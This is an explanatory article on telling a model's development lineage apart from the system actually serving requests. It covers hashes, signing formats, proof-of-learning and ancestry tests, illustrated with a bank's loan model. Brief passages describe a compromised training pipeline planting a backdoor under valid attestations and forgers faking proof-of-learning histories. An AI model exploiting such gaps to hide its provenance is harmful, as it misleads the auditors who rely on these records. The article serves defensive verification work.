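# Model development provenance and operational model identity in AI systems

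## What separates a model's development history from the identity of the model in use?

Model development provenance is the history of how an AI model was made: the earlier models it derives from, the data and code its developers used, and the training steps they ran. Operational model identity refers to which system answered a given request. People confuse the two because the word "model" covers both, and because a company that documents one carefully can appear to have documented the other. An auditor deciding whether last month's test results still hold, or an investigator asking why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, will usually need records of both.

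### From weights to served systems

A large language model is essentially a set of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. They can also make new checkpoints from old ones. They can fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific body of data, or merge two checkpoints. They can also quantize a checkpoint, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative. The parent models, data, code and training steps used to produce a checkpoint are its development provenance, or lineage.

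A checkpoint on a disk produces no output until someone loads it into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, on particular hardware. Operators nearly always add more: a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), safety filters, settings such as how much randomness to allow, and often a router that decides which model gets which request. All of this together is the served system. The served weights, meaning the parameters in memory, are one part of it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and running such models, uses separate terms for the checkpoint, the engine, the service (a running endpoint that accepts requests) and the run record, which describes the conditions behind a result.

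Evidence of how a checkpoint was made and evidence of what answered a particular request are found in different places. The developer creates the training records over the weeks or months before release. Only the host, the company that runs the model for others, is well placed to know what answered a request, and it has to record this at the time. The host may have had no part in developing the model.

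Even within a single research project, different records of a model contain different information. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, distinguishes three such records. The command that launches a training run gives only the intended settings, the checkpoint records how much training actually took place, and the exported file fixes the numbers that an evaluation uses. The paper recommends linking these records and never treating them as interchangeable.

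### One checkpoint, several systems; one name, several checkpoints

The distinction would be pedantic if every checkpoint had one served system and every name had one checkpoint. Neither is the case.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is the general release, with safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. A complete history of the weights would be the same for both and would not show which one had handled a particular question.

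One name can also cover several checkpoints. When a classifier (a model that screens requests) flags a request sent to Fable 5.1, the system can pass the conversation to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after cyber-related blocks and Claude Opus 5 after blocks on biology and AI research, so three checkpoints may operate under one name. The earlier Fable 5 worked in a similar way, with Opus 4.8 taking the higher-risk requests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

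Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and the fallback switched on, and found minor regressions on several dimensions because the fallback models were less aligned (and also less able to give harmful help). Predicting those scores from the weights of Fable 5.1 alone would have given slightly wrong results. The system card also uses "Mythos 5.1" for more than one configuration. It describes the evaluations as running the model without safeguards, but the fallback test ran it with every classifier except the cyber ones.

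A model's name can also stay the same when the checkpoint behind it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which made the model markedly more flattering, and rolled the change back within four days, keeping the same name throughout (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). An alias is a name that the operator may point to different checkpoints over time. A snapshot is a version identifier that the operator says refers to one fixed checkpoint, though when Ristea and Mavroudis queried OpenAI's dated snapshots for two months, the backend identifiers kept changing.

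Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, multiply the systems further. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 among the 29 on the platform they studied. They argue that what a customer uses is a "service object", which they write as

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t).$$

Here *v* is the label of the variant or checkpoint, *p* the provider, *π* the protocol (how software talks to the endpoint), *W* the amount of text the endpoint actually accepts, *C* the price, *L* the speed, *R* the reliability and *t* the time of measurement. The checkpoint is only one of the eight elements, and it appears only as a label. The definition suits a buyer better than an auditor, since it has a separate element for price but none for the system prompt or the filters. It comes from employees of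 a company that routes requests among hosts, who have a commercial interest in the finding that hosts differ, but the definition does not depend on that finding.

### A loan model that changes during the week

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a general-purpose checkpoint, A, on old loan files to produce B, which drafts decisions on loan applications. To save money, an engineer then quantizes B from 16 bits per weight to 8, producing B8. Software in the bank's branches sends every application to the name "loan-1", which points to B on Monday and B8 on Friday, so the branches see the same name on both days.

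A lineage record covers how a derivative was made, but not its deployment. Suppose the bank keeps a perfect one. It lists where A came from, which loan files went into the fine-tuning, the code and settings, the quantization tool, and a cryptographic hash of each of the three checkpoints (a short code computed from a file's contents, which for practical purposes no other file shares). An applicant whom the bank turned down on Friday asks what produced the decision. From this record, the bank can name three candidates, but it cannot tell whether B8 ever went into service, when the name moved, which system prompt was in force, or whether a filter overrode the draft.

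Now suppose the bank has a perfect deployment log but no lineage record. For every request, the log records the time, the hash of the weights in memory, the prompt, the settings, the engine version, the hardware and any filter that was triggered. The bank can therefore answer the applicant's question exactly. But a hash doesn't show which model the weights were derived from. The hash of B8 bears no resemblance to the hash of B, so an investigator with only the log could tell that the file had changed between Monday and Friday, but not that the new file was a compressed copy of the old one. If A's developer announces on Saturday that part of A's training data was corrupt, nobody at the bank can tell from the log whether the warning applies to loan-1.

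The bank could not fill that gap later by retraining the model, because training contains randomness that a rerun does not reproduce. With ordinary software, engineers can in principle regenerate a lost build log by repeating the build. For AI models, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record kept at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

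### Referential stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis have supplied a vocabulary for what goes wrong with loan-1. They start from conventional software security, where a vulnerability notice lists the versions it affects and anyone can check whether their own copy is among them. For that to work, the identifier has to lead back to one definite thing. They define a *resolution* as a mapping

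$$r : \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

from a set of identifiers to a set of system configurations, where ⊥ marks an identifier that leads nowhere. On Monday the resolution takes "loan-1" to a configuration containing B, and on Friday to one containing B8. If the bank retires the name in December, it resolves to ⊥.

A resolution has *referential stability* for an identifier over some context when every observation in that context leads to the same configuration. The context can be a stretch of time, a region, a group of users or a combination. Loan-1 is stable over Monday but not over the week. Stability depends on the lookup method as well as the name. A branch that has only the name cannot recover Monday's configuration on Friday, but a bank employee who looks up the name and a time in an accurate deployment log gets the same configuration whichever day they check.

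A claim about a system is *bound* for use in a given context if the identifier it relies on resolves to the same thing throughout that context. Otherwise it is unbound. Suppose an auditor tests loan-1 on Monday and reports that its recommendation never changes when only the applicant's name changes. The report is bound as a claim about Monday but unbound if the bank shows it to a regulator as a claim about the whole week, even though the auditor made no mistake and the finding may well hold for B8 too.

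Ristea and Mavroudis split such a claim into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that the auditor tested some configuration and that it had the property. The referential assertion is that other people who use the name in the stated context reach that same configuration. Either can fail without the other. A bound claim can still be false because the test was poor. An unbound claim can be true by luck, but it gives later readers no procedure for finding out which system it was about.

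The model in use can diverge from its development history without anyone acting in bad faith. Ristea and Mavroudis describe maintenance as the usual cause, since operators change weights, prompts, filters and hardware on their own schedules without changing the public name. The engineer who made B8, for example, wanted to cut costs.

The auditor could try to repair the claim by citing B's hash instead of the name. Because the hash is stable, the claim would then always refer to B. But it would no longer describe what loan-1 customers encountered on Friday. The hash also identifies only the served weights, so a new system prompt on Tuesday would not change it.

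### How much may change before it is a different model?

Ristea and Mavroudis define an identifier as unstable when it resolves to more than one "materially different" configuration. So whether loan-1 was unstable that week depends on whether B and B8 differ materially, and researchers set very different thresholds for a material difference.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, define a model's identity broadly, as its family and parameter scale (the number of its weights). Moving from 16-bit weights to 8-bit or 4-bit ones produces a variant with the same identity, so B and B8 are one model. They test for changes of precision with a separate diagnostic, but do not count them as substitution. Taken literally, their definition also implies that fine-tuning the general-purpose model A into the bank's loan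 assessor B left its identity unchanged, because A and B share a family and a size.

A narrower rule identifies a model by its exact weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* defines a checkpoint as the exact object under test, including its revision or quantized derivative, so B and B8 are two checkpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis go furthest, including in the configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, such as weights, prompts, filters, tools, hardware and routing.

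| What happens to loan-1 | Family and size | Exact weights | Whole configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model of the same family replaces B | different | different | different |
| A replaces B | same | different | different |
| B8 replaces B | same | different | different |
| B stays, with a new system prompt | same | same | different |

There is evidence that the finer distinctions affect results. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. More than a fifth of them had "model ambiguity", meaning that a reader would struggle to determine which model instance had produced the result. In the paper's own experiments, changing the snapshot or the level of quantization altered how well models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and significantly shifted precision and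 recall, two standard measures of a detector's accuracy. The bank therefore cannot assume without testing that B8 would treat loan applicants the same way as B, although these results do not prove that it would treat them differently.

Evidence also supports the wider rule. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a blinded test in which profiles built from models' one-word answers on one service correctly identified all ten models on a second host (with so few models, the 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%). The paper also notes that equality tests, which check whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers, can still distinguish hosts of the same model. Two endpoints can differ measurably while both are closer to the same known model than to any other. B8 could easily be recognisable as B yet fail an equality test against it.

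Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which claim someone wants to check. Zhang and colleagues want to catch hosts that charge for a large model and run a cheaper one, so family and size come close to describing what the customer paid for. Someone worried about corrupt training data in A needs to establish descent, and B and B8 are equally exposed regardless of precision. The auditor's finding about applicants' names concerns behaviour, so anything that may alter behaviour matters, including the system prompt. The applicant turned down on Friday has a claim about one answer, so the only relevant system is the one that produced it. Li and colleagues similarly separate claims about exact weights, named variants and whole families, and they do not assert that the hosts they measured run identical checkpoints. The law adds its own thresholds, such as the "substantial modification"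 that, on Ristea and Mavroudis's reading, California's SB-53 requires developers to disclose.

People still disagree about who should have to test a change that looks trivial. A routine software update could void Monday's audit under the whole-configuration rule, while the family-and-size rule would allow a change that affected applicants to go through without a new audit. The word "materially" doesn't settle this by itself, because nobody can say whether quantizing B made a material difference to loan decisions until someone has tested B8 on them. For a safety or fairness claim, it seems right that the party relying on the old result should do that testing.

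An organisation can also adopt one rule on paper and follow another in practice. Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, studies this for record systems in general. A system's declaration defines which records count as the same thing, and its working mechanisms may group them differently even when every individual record is correct. Suppose the bank's policy is that quantization does not make a new model, but its risk software opens a new validation file whenever the weights' hash changes. B and B8 are then what Case calls a divergence witness, a pair that the declaration merges and the mechanism separates. Her test detects only divergence in that direction. If the policy had treated B and B8 as different models, the shared name loan-1 would have merged them, but a merge by a single mechanism does not fail the test. The merge is the more dangerous error for anyone relying on Monday's audit.

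### An endpoint name is not a model identity

Engineers who serve many checkpoints through a few endpoints need a way to tell which version is in use. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the method used by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which trained specialised versions of the DeepSeek-V4 models. The team's first design principle is that a served model name, an IP address and a port identify where requests enter, not the version of the model. Engineers find the version in a manifest, a structured file in the same directory as the weights, and in the training lineage recorded during earlier stages. Several versions can then take turns behind one endpoint name without confusion about which weights are in use.

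The second principle is that every stage records its actual file paths and settings in its own manifest as soon as it finishes, because people forget or alter them later. The five stages are continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment, and evaluation. The deployment script reads the manifest stored beside the weights and writes a new one that links those weights to an endpoint. The evaluation software can also read the deployment manifest, but this is optional, and without it the team cannot automatically trace the scores to specific weights.

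The third principle lets the team add older experiments after the fact, using whatever configuration files and checkpoints survive. This is in tension with the second principle, which treats later reconstruction as suspect, so the team labels each link by the strength of its evidence. A link rates highest when one stage directly read the manifest of the stage before it, lower when the software only matched file paths in two separate records, and "missing" when there is too little information to connect the two stages.

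At the bank, these rules would have stopped anyone from writing "loan-1" in an audit report as though it named a model. But they would have missed some errors, because the manifest fields the team lists are paths and identifiers, with no hash of the weights. If an engineer copied B8 over the old files in B's directory, the manifest would still describe B, and the next deployment would be misidentified as B with the highest confidence label.

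## What do records of a model's development contain, and how can they be checked?

A hash of the weights in the manifest would have exposed the overwritten file. The rest of a development record is meant to show how B came to exist, and an outsider can check some parts of it much more easily than others.

### From parent checkpoint to final hash

The record for B, the bank's loan assessor, starts with its parent, A. It needs A's revision as well as its name, because the developer may have uploaded several revisions under that name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* gives the example of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the parent's weights frozen. Loading an adapter onto a revision other than the one it was trained on produces undefined behaviour. Some models have more than one parent. A merged checkpoint inherits from every checkpoint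 that went into it, and a distilled model depends on the larger model it learns to imitate.

Published guidance does not always specify the revision of a parent model. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to fill in a widely used record format, and its worked example of ancestry is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The example names the parent but gives no revision, so a reader cannot tell which upload of the model was used.

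The bank should keep a frozen copy of the loan files it used to train the model, with a hash, because the source may change later without a new version number. For instance, an outside supplier might alter how it cleans its data. The record should also cover what the bank did to the files before training, such as filtering, removing duplicates and labelling, since each step changes what the model learns from.

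The code and configuration include the training script and settings such as the learning rate. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for recording how software is built, separates what a user asked for from what the system fetched. A user may ask for the "main" branch of a code repository, which can change every day, so the record should also include the exact version that "main" pointed to when the job ran. The name "loan-1" caused the same problem in deployment.

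The environment is the software and hardware that a training job runs on, including the machine learning framework, the graphics drivers and the container image (the package of software that the job runs inside). A driver update can change numerical results even if nobody edits the training script. Many jobs share a base image, so one patch from its supplier can change the environment for all of them.

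Training also produces logs, test scores and intermediate checkpoints. SLSA classes logs as "byproducts", which an organisation may keep for debugging or incident response. These records matter more for AI models than the term "byproducts" suggests, because most methods for proving how a model was trained need the intermediate checkpoints.

Anyone who modifies the model later should add to the record. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that producers must sign every derivative, including quantized ones. B8 therefore needs its own entry, with B as its parent. Each entry ends with the hash of the resulting weights, so that readers can tell which file it describes.

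### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash has the same length however large the file is, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Someone who has the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore check a 100-gigabyte download by comparing 64 characters.

A digital signature links a document to the holder of a particular key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed that exact document. The check fails if someone has changed the document since it was signed or signed it with a different key.

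People checking a signature still need to know whose key made it. Traditionally, a certificate identifies the key's owner, who has to guard the key for years. Sigstore, a newer system, issues short-lived certificates tied to an account such as an email address, and records each signing in a public log where entries can be added but not deleted. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com.

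A model is usually a folder of files, so the publisher signs a manifest that lists every file with its hash. According to CoSAI, the user's software verifies the model by checking the signature on the manifest, then recomputing each file's hash and comparing it with the one listed. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication.

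### What each format asserts

Several of these records share a common wrapper, the statement defined in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. Its main parts are the files it is about, the type of claim, and the claim itself. Software matches the files "purely by digest", meaning by their hashes, so the claim still applies to a file that has been renamed.

SLSA's build provenance is one type of claim that fits into this wrapper. It is a statement that a particular build platform produced certain files by running a stated process on stated inputs. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers less. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as covering a list of files and their hashes, with fields for training data sources and hardware still to come. At that stage,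 a signature could show who had released a model but almost nothing about how they had made it.

A bill of materials is an inventory. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover models and datasets. In CycloneDX, a "pedigree" section lists a model's ancestors and any known descendants. CycloneDX can also list each quantized version in a repository as a separate component, so B and B8 would have their own entries. Governments have started to set expectations for what these inventories should contain. The G7's minimum elements for AI fall into seven groups, including models, dataset properties and infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*.

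| Format | What it asserts | Who normally signs | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto Statement | A claim of a stated type about files with these hashes | Whoever makes the claim | 1.0 |
| SLSA build provenance | This platform made these files from these inputs | The operator of the build platform | 1.2 |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | These are the files the signer released | The model's publisher | 1.0 |
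| CycloneDX ML-BOM | The model has these components, ancestors and datasets | The supplier, if anyone (signing is optional) | 1.7 |
| SPDX AI profile | Similar to CycloneDX | The supplier, if anyone (signing is optional) | Introduced in 3.0 |

SLSA lists 1.2 as its current version. CycloneDX 1.7 dates from December 2025, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025), and version 2.0 is in development. Adoption of model signing is uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, while IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

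### Intact, signed and true

People who say that a model has "verified provenance" may mean that the file has not changed since someone recorded its hash (integrity), that the holder of a particular key made a particular statement (authorship), or that the events in the statement happened (truth). Hashes and signatures can establish integrity and authorship very firmly, but not truth.

Suppose the bank had hired a contractor to make B. The contract required it to leave out the loan files from one branch, where staff had been turning down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The contractor trained on all the files anyway, because the model scored better with more data. It then wrote a provenance statement that gave the correct hash of B but named the cleaned dataset, also with its correct hash, as the only training data. It signed the statement with its own key.

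The bank confirms that the hash of the delivered file matches the statement, that the signature is valid, and that the dataset's hash matches its own copy of the cleaned files. These are all the checks it can make, and they all pass even though the statement is false. The statement lists the hashes of the dataset and the weights, but no calculation connects them, so the bank has only the contractor's word that the weights were trained on that dataset.

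The signature is still useful to the bank because the contractor cannot deny having made the claim if the truth comes out. CoSAI builds its approach on this idea, which it calls the claimant model. Consumers first decide which signers to trust, then check the signatures, and trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. That only helps once somebody has discovered the falsehood. CoSAI also goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence", because a signed false statement gives the bank better evidence against the contractor than an unsigned one would.

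SLSA reduces the problem by having the build platform write the record, so the person who requested the job doesn't have to be trusted to do it. If the contractor had trained B on a platform that the bank trusted, and the platform had recorded each dataset it loaded, the contractor would have found it much harder to lie. But even at its demanding Build Level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing everything a job fetches. If a training script downloaded the excluded files halfway through, the list might not include them.

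Anyone who relies on these records also has to trust the platform, which in SLSA's definition includes its hardware and the people who run it. An older version of the specification, SLSA 0.2, says there is "no option but to trust the builder". Early in 2026, attackers compromised the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites the case to show how a compromised pipeline can issue valid signatures for malicious output, since the legitimate system did produce it. Similarly, an attacker who controlled a training cluster could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and the poisoned checkpoint would come with a complete and valid set of attestations.

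A signed statement can also be true but concern the wrong model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that a check for an approved signer accepts anything that signer has signed. Someone who controlled the bank's storage could replace B with last year's loan model, and the signature would still pass. Kliukovkin proposes that the check also require the expected model name and version.

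*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) offers a more general rule, which is to decide in advance what each kind of source can establish and reject any claim that goes further. A build platform can establish which script it ran, for example, but not that the loan files were representative. Listing a model's components in an inventory does not show that the model meets a requirement. The rule would not have caught the contractor, but it would have made the bank ask why it should treat the contractor's own statement as proof of what the contractor had trained on.

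### Why a rerun rarely settles the matter

Users of ordinary software don't always have to trust whoever built it. Some projects set up their builds so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare hashes, and a mismatch can reveal tampering.

Model training rarely works this way. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and may not do them in the same order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they compound over millions of training steps. If the bank repeated the contractor's training exactly as described, it would get a different hash from B's even if the contractor had been honest, so it could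 learn nothing from the mismatch.

A full rerun also takes about as much computing as the original training. The bank could probably afford that for B, which it made with a modest amount of fine-tuning, but it could not afford it for A, since only a small number of organisations train general-purpose models from scratch.

A rerun can still support weaker claims. The CycloneDX guide lists reproducing a model among the benefits of a good record, and a second run from the same recipe should reach roughly the same accuracy. If it falls far short, the bank has reason to investigate. But similar accuracy does not show that B came from that recipe, because a competent attacker would make sure that a backdoor left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

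Some steps are easier to check. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* recommends separating steps that always give the same output, such as quantization, from those that do not. With the same tool and settings, the bank could quantize B again and compare the result's hash with B8's. If the hashes matched, the bank would not need to trust the engineer's account of how B8 was made, only someone's account of the training that turned A into B.

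Investigators have to rely mostly on the record made at the time of that training step, so it matters who wrote it and when. A record that the training platform sends to a public log during the run is stronger evidence than one that an employee writes after a complaint. The platform's record could still be false, but anyone who falsified it had to do so before knowing what an investigator would ask.

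### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Researchers have tried to replace the signer's word with evidence from the training itself. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known method in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help a developer show that it had really trained a model and had not stolen it. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records which batches of data it used in between. A verifier later picks some of these segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, and repeats the *k* steps. If $W_{t+k}$ is the checkpoint the developer saved and $W'_{t+k}$ is the one the verifier gets, the segment passes when

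$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta.$$

The tolerance δ allows for the small differences that hardware causes over a short segment. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so these differences do not build up over the whole run. To save effort, the verifier repeats only a few segments. It starts with those where the weights changed most, because a forged history is likely to contain an unusually large change somewhere.

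Saving checkpoints takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thousand checkpoints would need about 14 terabytes, not counting the extra state that training software keeps. The developer must also let the verifier see its data and intermediate weights, which many companies would refuse to do.

Proof-of-learning assumes that faking a training history takes at least as much computing as training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Rui Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forger who has only the final weights can do it with much less. The forger invents a series of checkpoints leading up to those weights, then makes small changes to the training data until rerunning each segment of training lands within δ of the next invented checkpoint. Some of the researchers who proposed proof-of-learning later found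 further attacks, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), and concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks learn.

If the tolerance δ were zero, honest developers would fail the check because of rounding, but any larger value leaves some room for a forged record to pass.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a question closer to the bank's, namely which data produced a set of weights. It describes proof-of-training-data, a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of the answer. The developer hands over a "training transcript", which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can repeat segments of the training, as in proof-of-learning, but can also use a test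 that needs less computation. Models briefly memorise what they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches that came immediately before it. If it does not, the developer probably did not train on those batches. The protocol also fixes the order of the data so that the developer cannot choose it freely, which makes it harder to construct batches that fit a false history. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught the attacks on proof-of-learning that were known at the time.

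The contractor's lie would be hard to catch with this method. The memorisation test can show that the contractor used the files it listed, but not that it used no others. To detect the extra files, the bank would have to repeat a segment of the training run in which they had made a noticeable difference. A few hundred files spread over a long run might never make a noticeable difference in any segment, and a backdoor may need very little data.

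### Exact replication and mathematical proof

Another approach is to remove the randomness so that δ can be zero. In Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer trained at higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded the direction of rounding in close cases. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor could then get exactly the same weights. If the hashes differed, the two sides could search their saved checkpoints for the first step at which they disagreed. The method worked for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but the auditor still had to repeat the entire training run.

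*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disputes over a training result without the referee rerunning the whole job. Several companies run the same training job, using software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. If their results differ, the referee narrows the disagreement to one operation and recomputes only that operation. The method works only if at least one company is honest, and someone has to pay to run the job more than once.

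Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and disclose nothing else about it, would remove the need to trust an auditor or reveal the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues produced such proofs for training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each proof took a fraction of a second to check, but creating one took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and many current language models are hundreds of times larger than that classifier.

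Large developers could not easily adopt any of these methods today. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* also considers having secure hardware sign a record of the run, and comparing reruns statistically instead of by hash. It calls both promising but says neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs. The bank's fine-tuning job is small, so exact replication looks realistic if the bank writes the requirement into the contract before training begins.

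A perfect proof could show that B came from a dataset with a particular hash, but not that the files in that dataset describe real loans or that the bank had permission to use them. A person would have to check those things against other records.

### A verified record of a model that may not be running

Even if the bank has replicated the training of B, repeated the quantization that produced B8, and confirmed every hash and signature, it still has only a lineage record. It therefore cannot tell Friday's applicant whether B or B8 handled the application.

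The bank, as operator, could check the hash again each time it loads the weights, creating a new record of what was in memory at that moment. The development record itself covers only the file. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that signatures on model files do not cover the model's outputs, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific version of the model.

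## Can a model's ancestry be tested without its records?

Sometimes a model has no development record, or its only record comes from a party with a reason to lie. Suppose the bank had bought its loan model from a vendor that claimed to have trained it from scratch. If A's developer then announced that part of A's training data was corrupt, the bank would want to know whether its model descends from A, regardless of the vendor's claim. A developer who suspects that someone has built on its model in breach of the licence would also want to know whether one model descends from the other. Researchers have built several tests that try to determine a model's ancestry by examining the model itself.

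### How descent leaves traces

Because fine-tuning uses far less data and computation than the original training, a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's behaviour, especially on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't touch. B assesses loans differently from A, but the two will often choose the same next word when continuing a sentence about astronomy. B8's weights are B's weights after rounding, so B8 should resemble A about as closely as B does.

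Someone who has both sets of weights can look for the traces there. B's weights should be close to A's, which would be unlikely if the two models had started from different random numbers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that compare models' intermediate calculations, their gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) or the distribution of their attention weights. Comparing weights number by number is easy to defeat, because anyone can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its outputs. The larger problem is that most commercial hosts don't release the weights, so an outsider has to work from the outputs.

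### The null hypothesis and what a rejection proves

Most formal tests of ancestry start from a null hypothesis, roughly that the suspect model has no connection with the candidate parent. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

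The exact wording of the null hypothesis determines what a rejection proves. "Not descended from A" could mean that the suspect model is no more similar to A than to ten other models, or that it is statistically independent of the training run that produced A. Models can resemble each other for reasons other than descent, so rejecting the similarity hypothesis leaves other explanations open. Rejecting independence is much stronger evidence of descent, but testing it requires inside information about how A was made.

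Failing to reject either one proves little, because the tester may have used too few prompts to detect a real connection.

Some tests need only the text that the suspect model returns. Others need log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word).

### Agreement with a parent and with unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only text. The tester gives the suspect and the candidate parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compares the first token that each produces. Sentences with an obvious ending are no use, since any competent model would complete them in the same way. If *f* is the candidate parent, *g* the suspect and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the prompts, their agreement is

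$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)],$$

which is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

An agreement of 60% means little by itself, because unrelated models often agree too. The tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models, which do similar work to the candidate parent but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. If the suspect's agreement is $\mu$ with the candidate and $\mu_i$ with control *i*, the null hypothesis is that $\mu \le \mu_i$. The tester has to reject this for every control before concluding that the suspect descends from the candidate, using thresholds tightened by a standard correction for the number of comparisons.

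Suppose the bank's model agrees with A on 70% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. The gap is about 12 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If agreement with A were only 57%, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors and the tester could not reject the null hypothesis.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, all with at most about 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent-child links it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (recall). Choosing prompts on which known models tend to disagree cut the number needed to 500 with similar accuracy, but the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold for prompts chosen this way.

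Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, although more data normally makes a statistical test more reliable. The extra prompts let the tester detect smaller similarities, some of which have causes other than descent. The number of prompts should therefore depend on the test's purpose. A developer planning to sue over a licence should worry most about false accusations, while the bank should worry more about missing a real link to corrupt data. With recall of 80–90%, a negative result wouldn't rule out such a link.

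Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% among general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection. If the suspect and the candidate are both coding models and the controls are not, the two will look related even if they are not.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear false positive. It involved two 1.4-billion-weight models from Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. The two were trained separately, one on a large dataset and the other on the same dataset with duplicates removed. They agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned derivative on only 77%. The test gave this independent pair a p-value of about $10^{-5}$, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence that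 they were related. None of the ten controls was another Pythia model. A control trained on the same data might have prevented the error, but such a control is hard to find when the candidate's training data is secret.

### The order of the training examples

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for traces of the order in which A saw its training examples, which an independent training run would not share even if it used the same data. Like proof-of-training-data, their test relies on models remembering recent examples best, but it also uses the faint traces that earlier ones leave. The method is called "palimpsestic" after the palimpsest, a manuscript page that has been erased and written on again. Developers normally shuffle their training data randomly, so a model trained independently should not favour the examples that A saw last.

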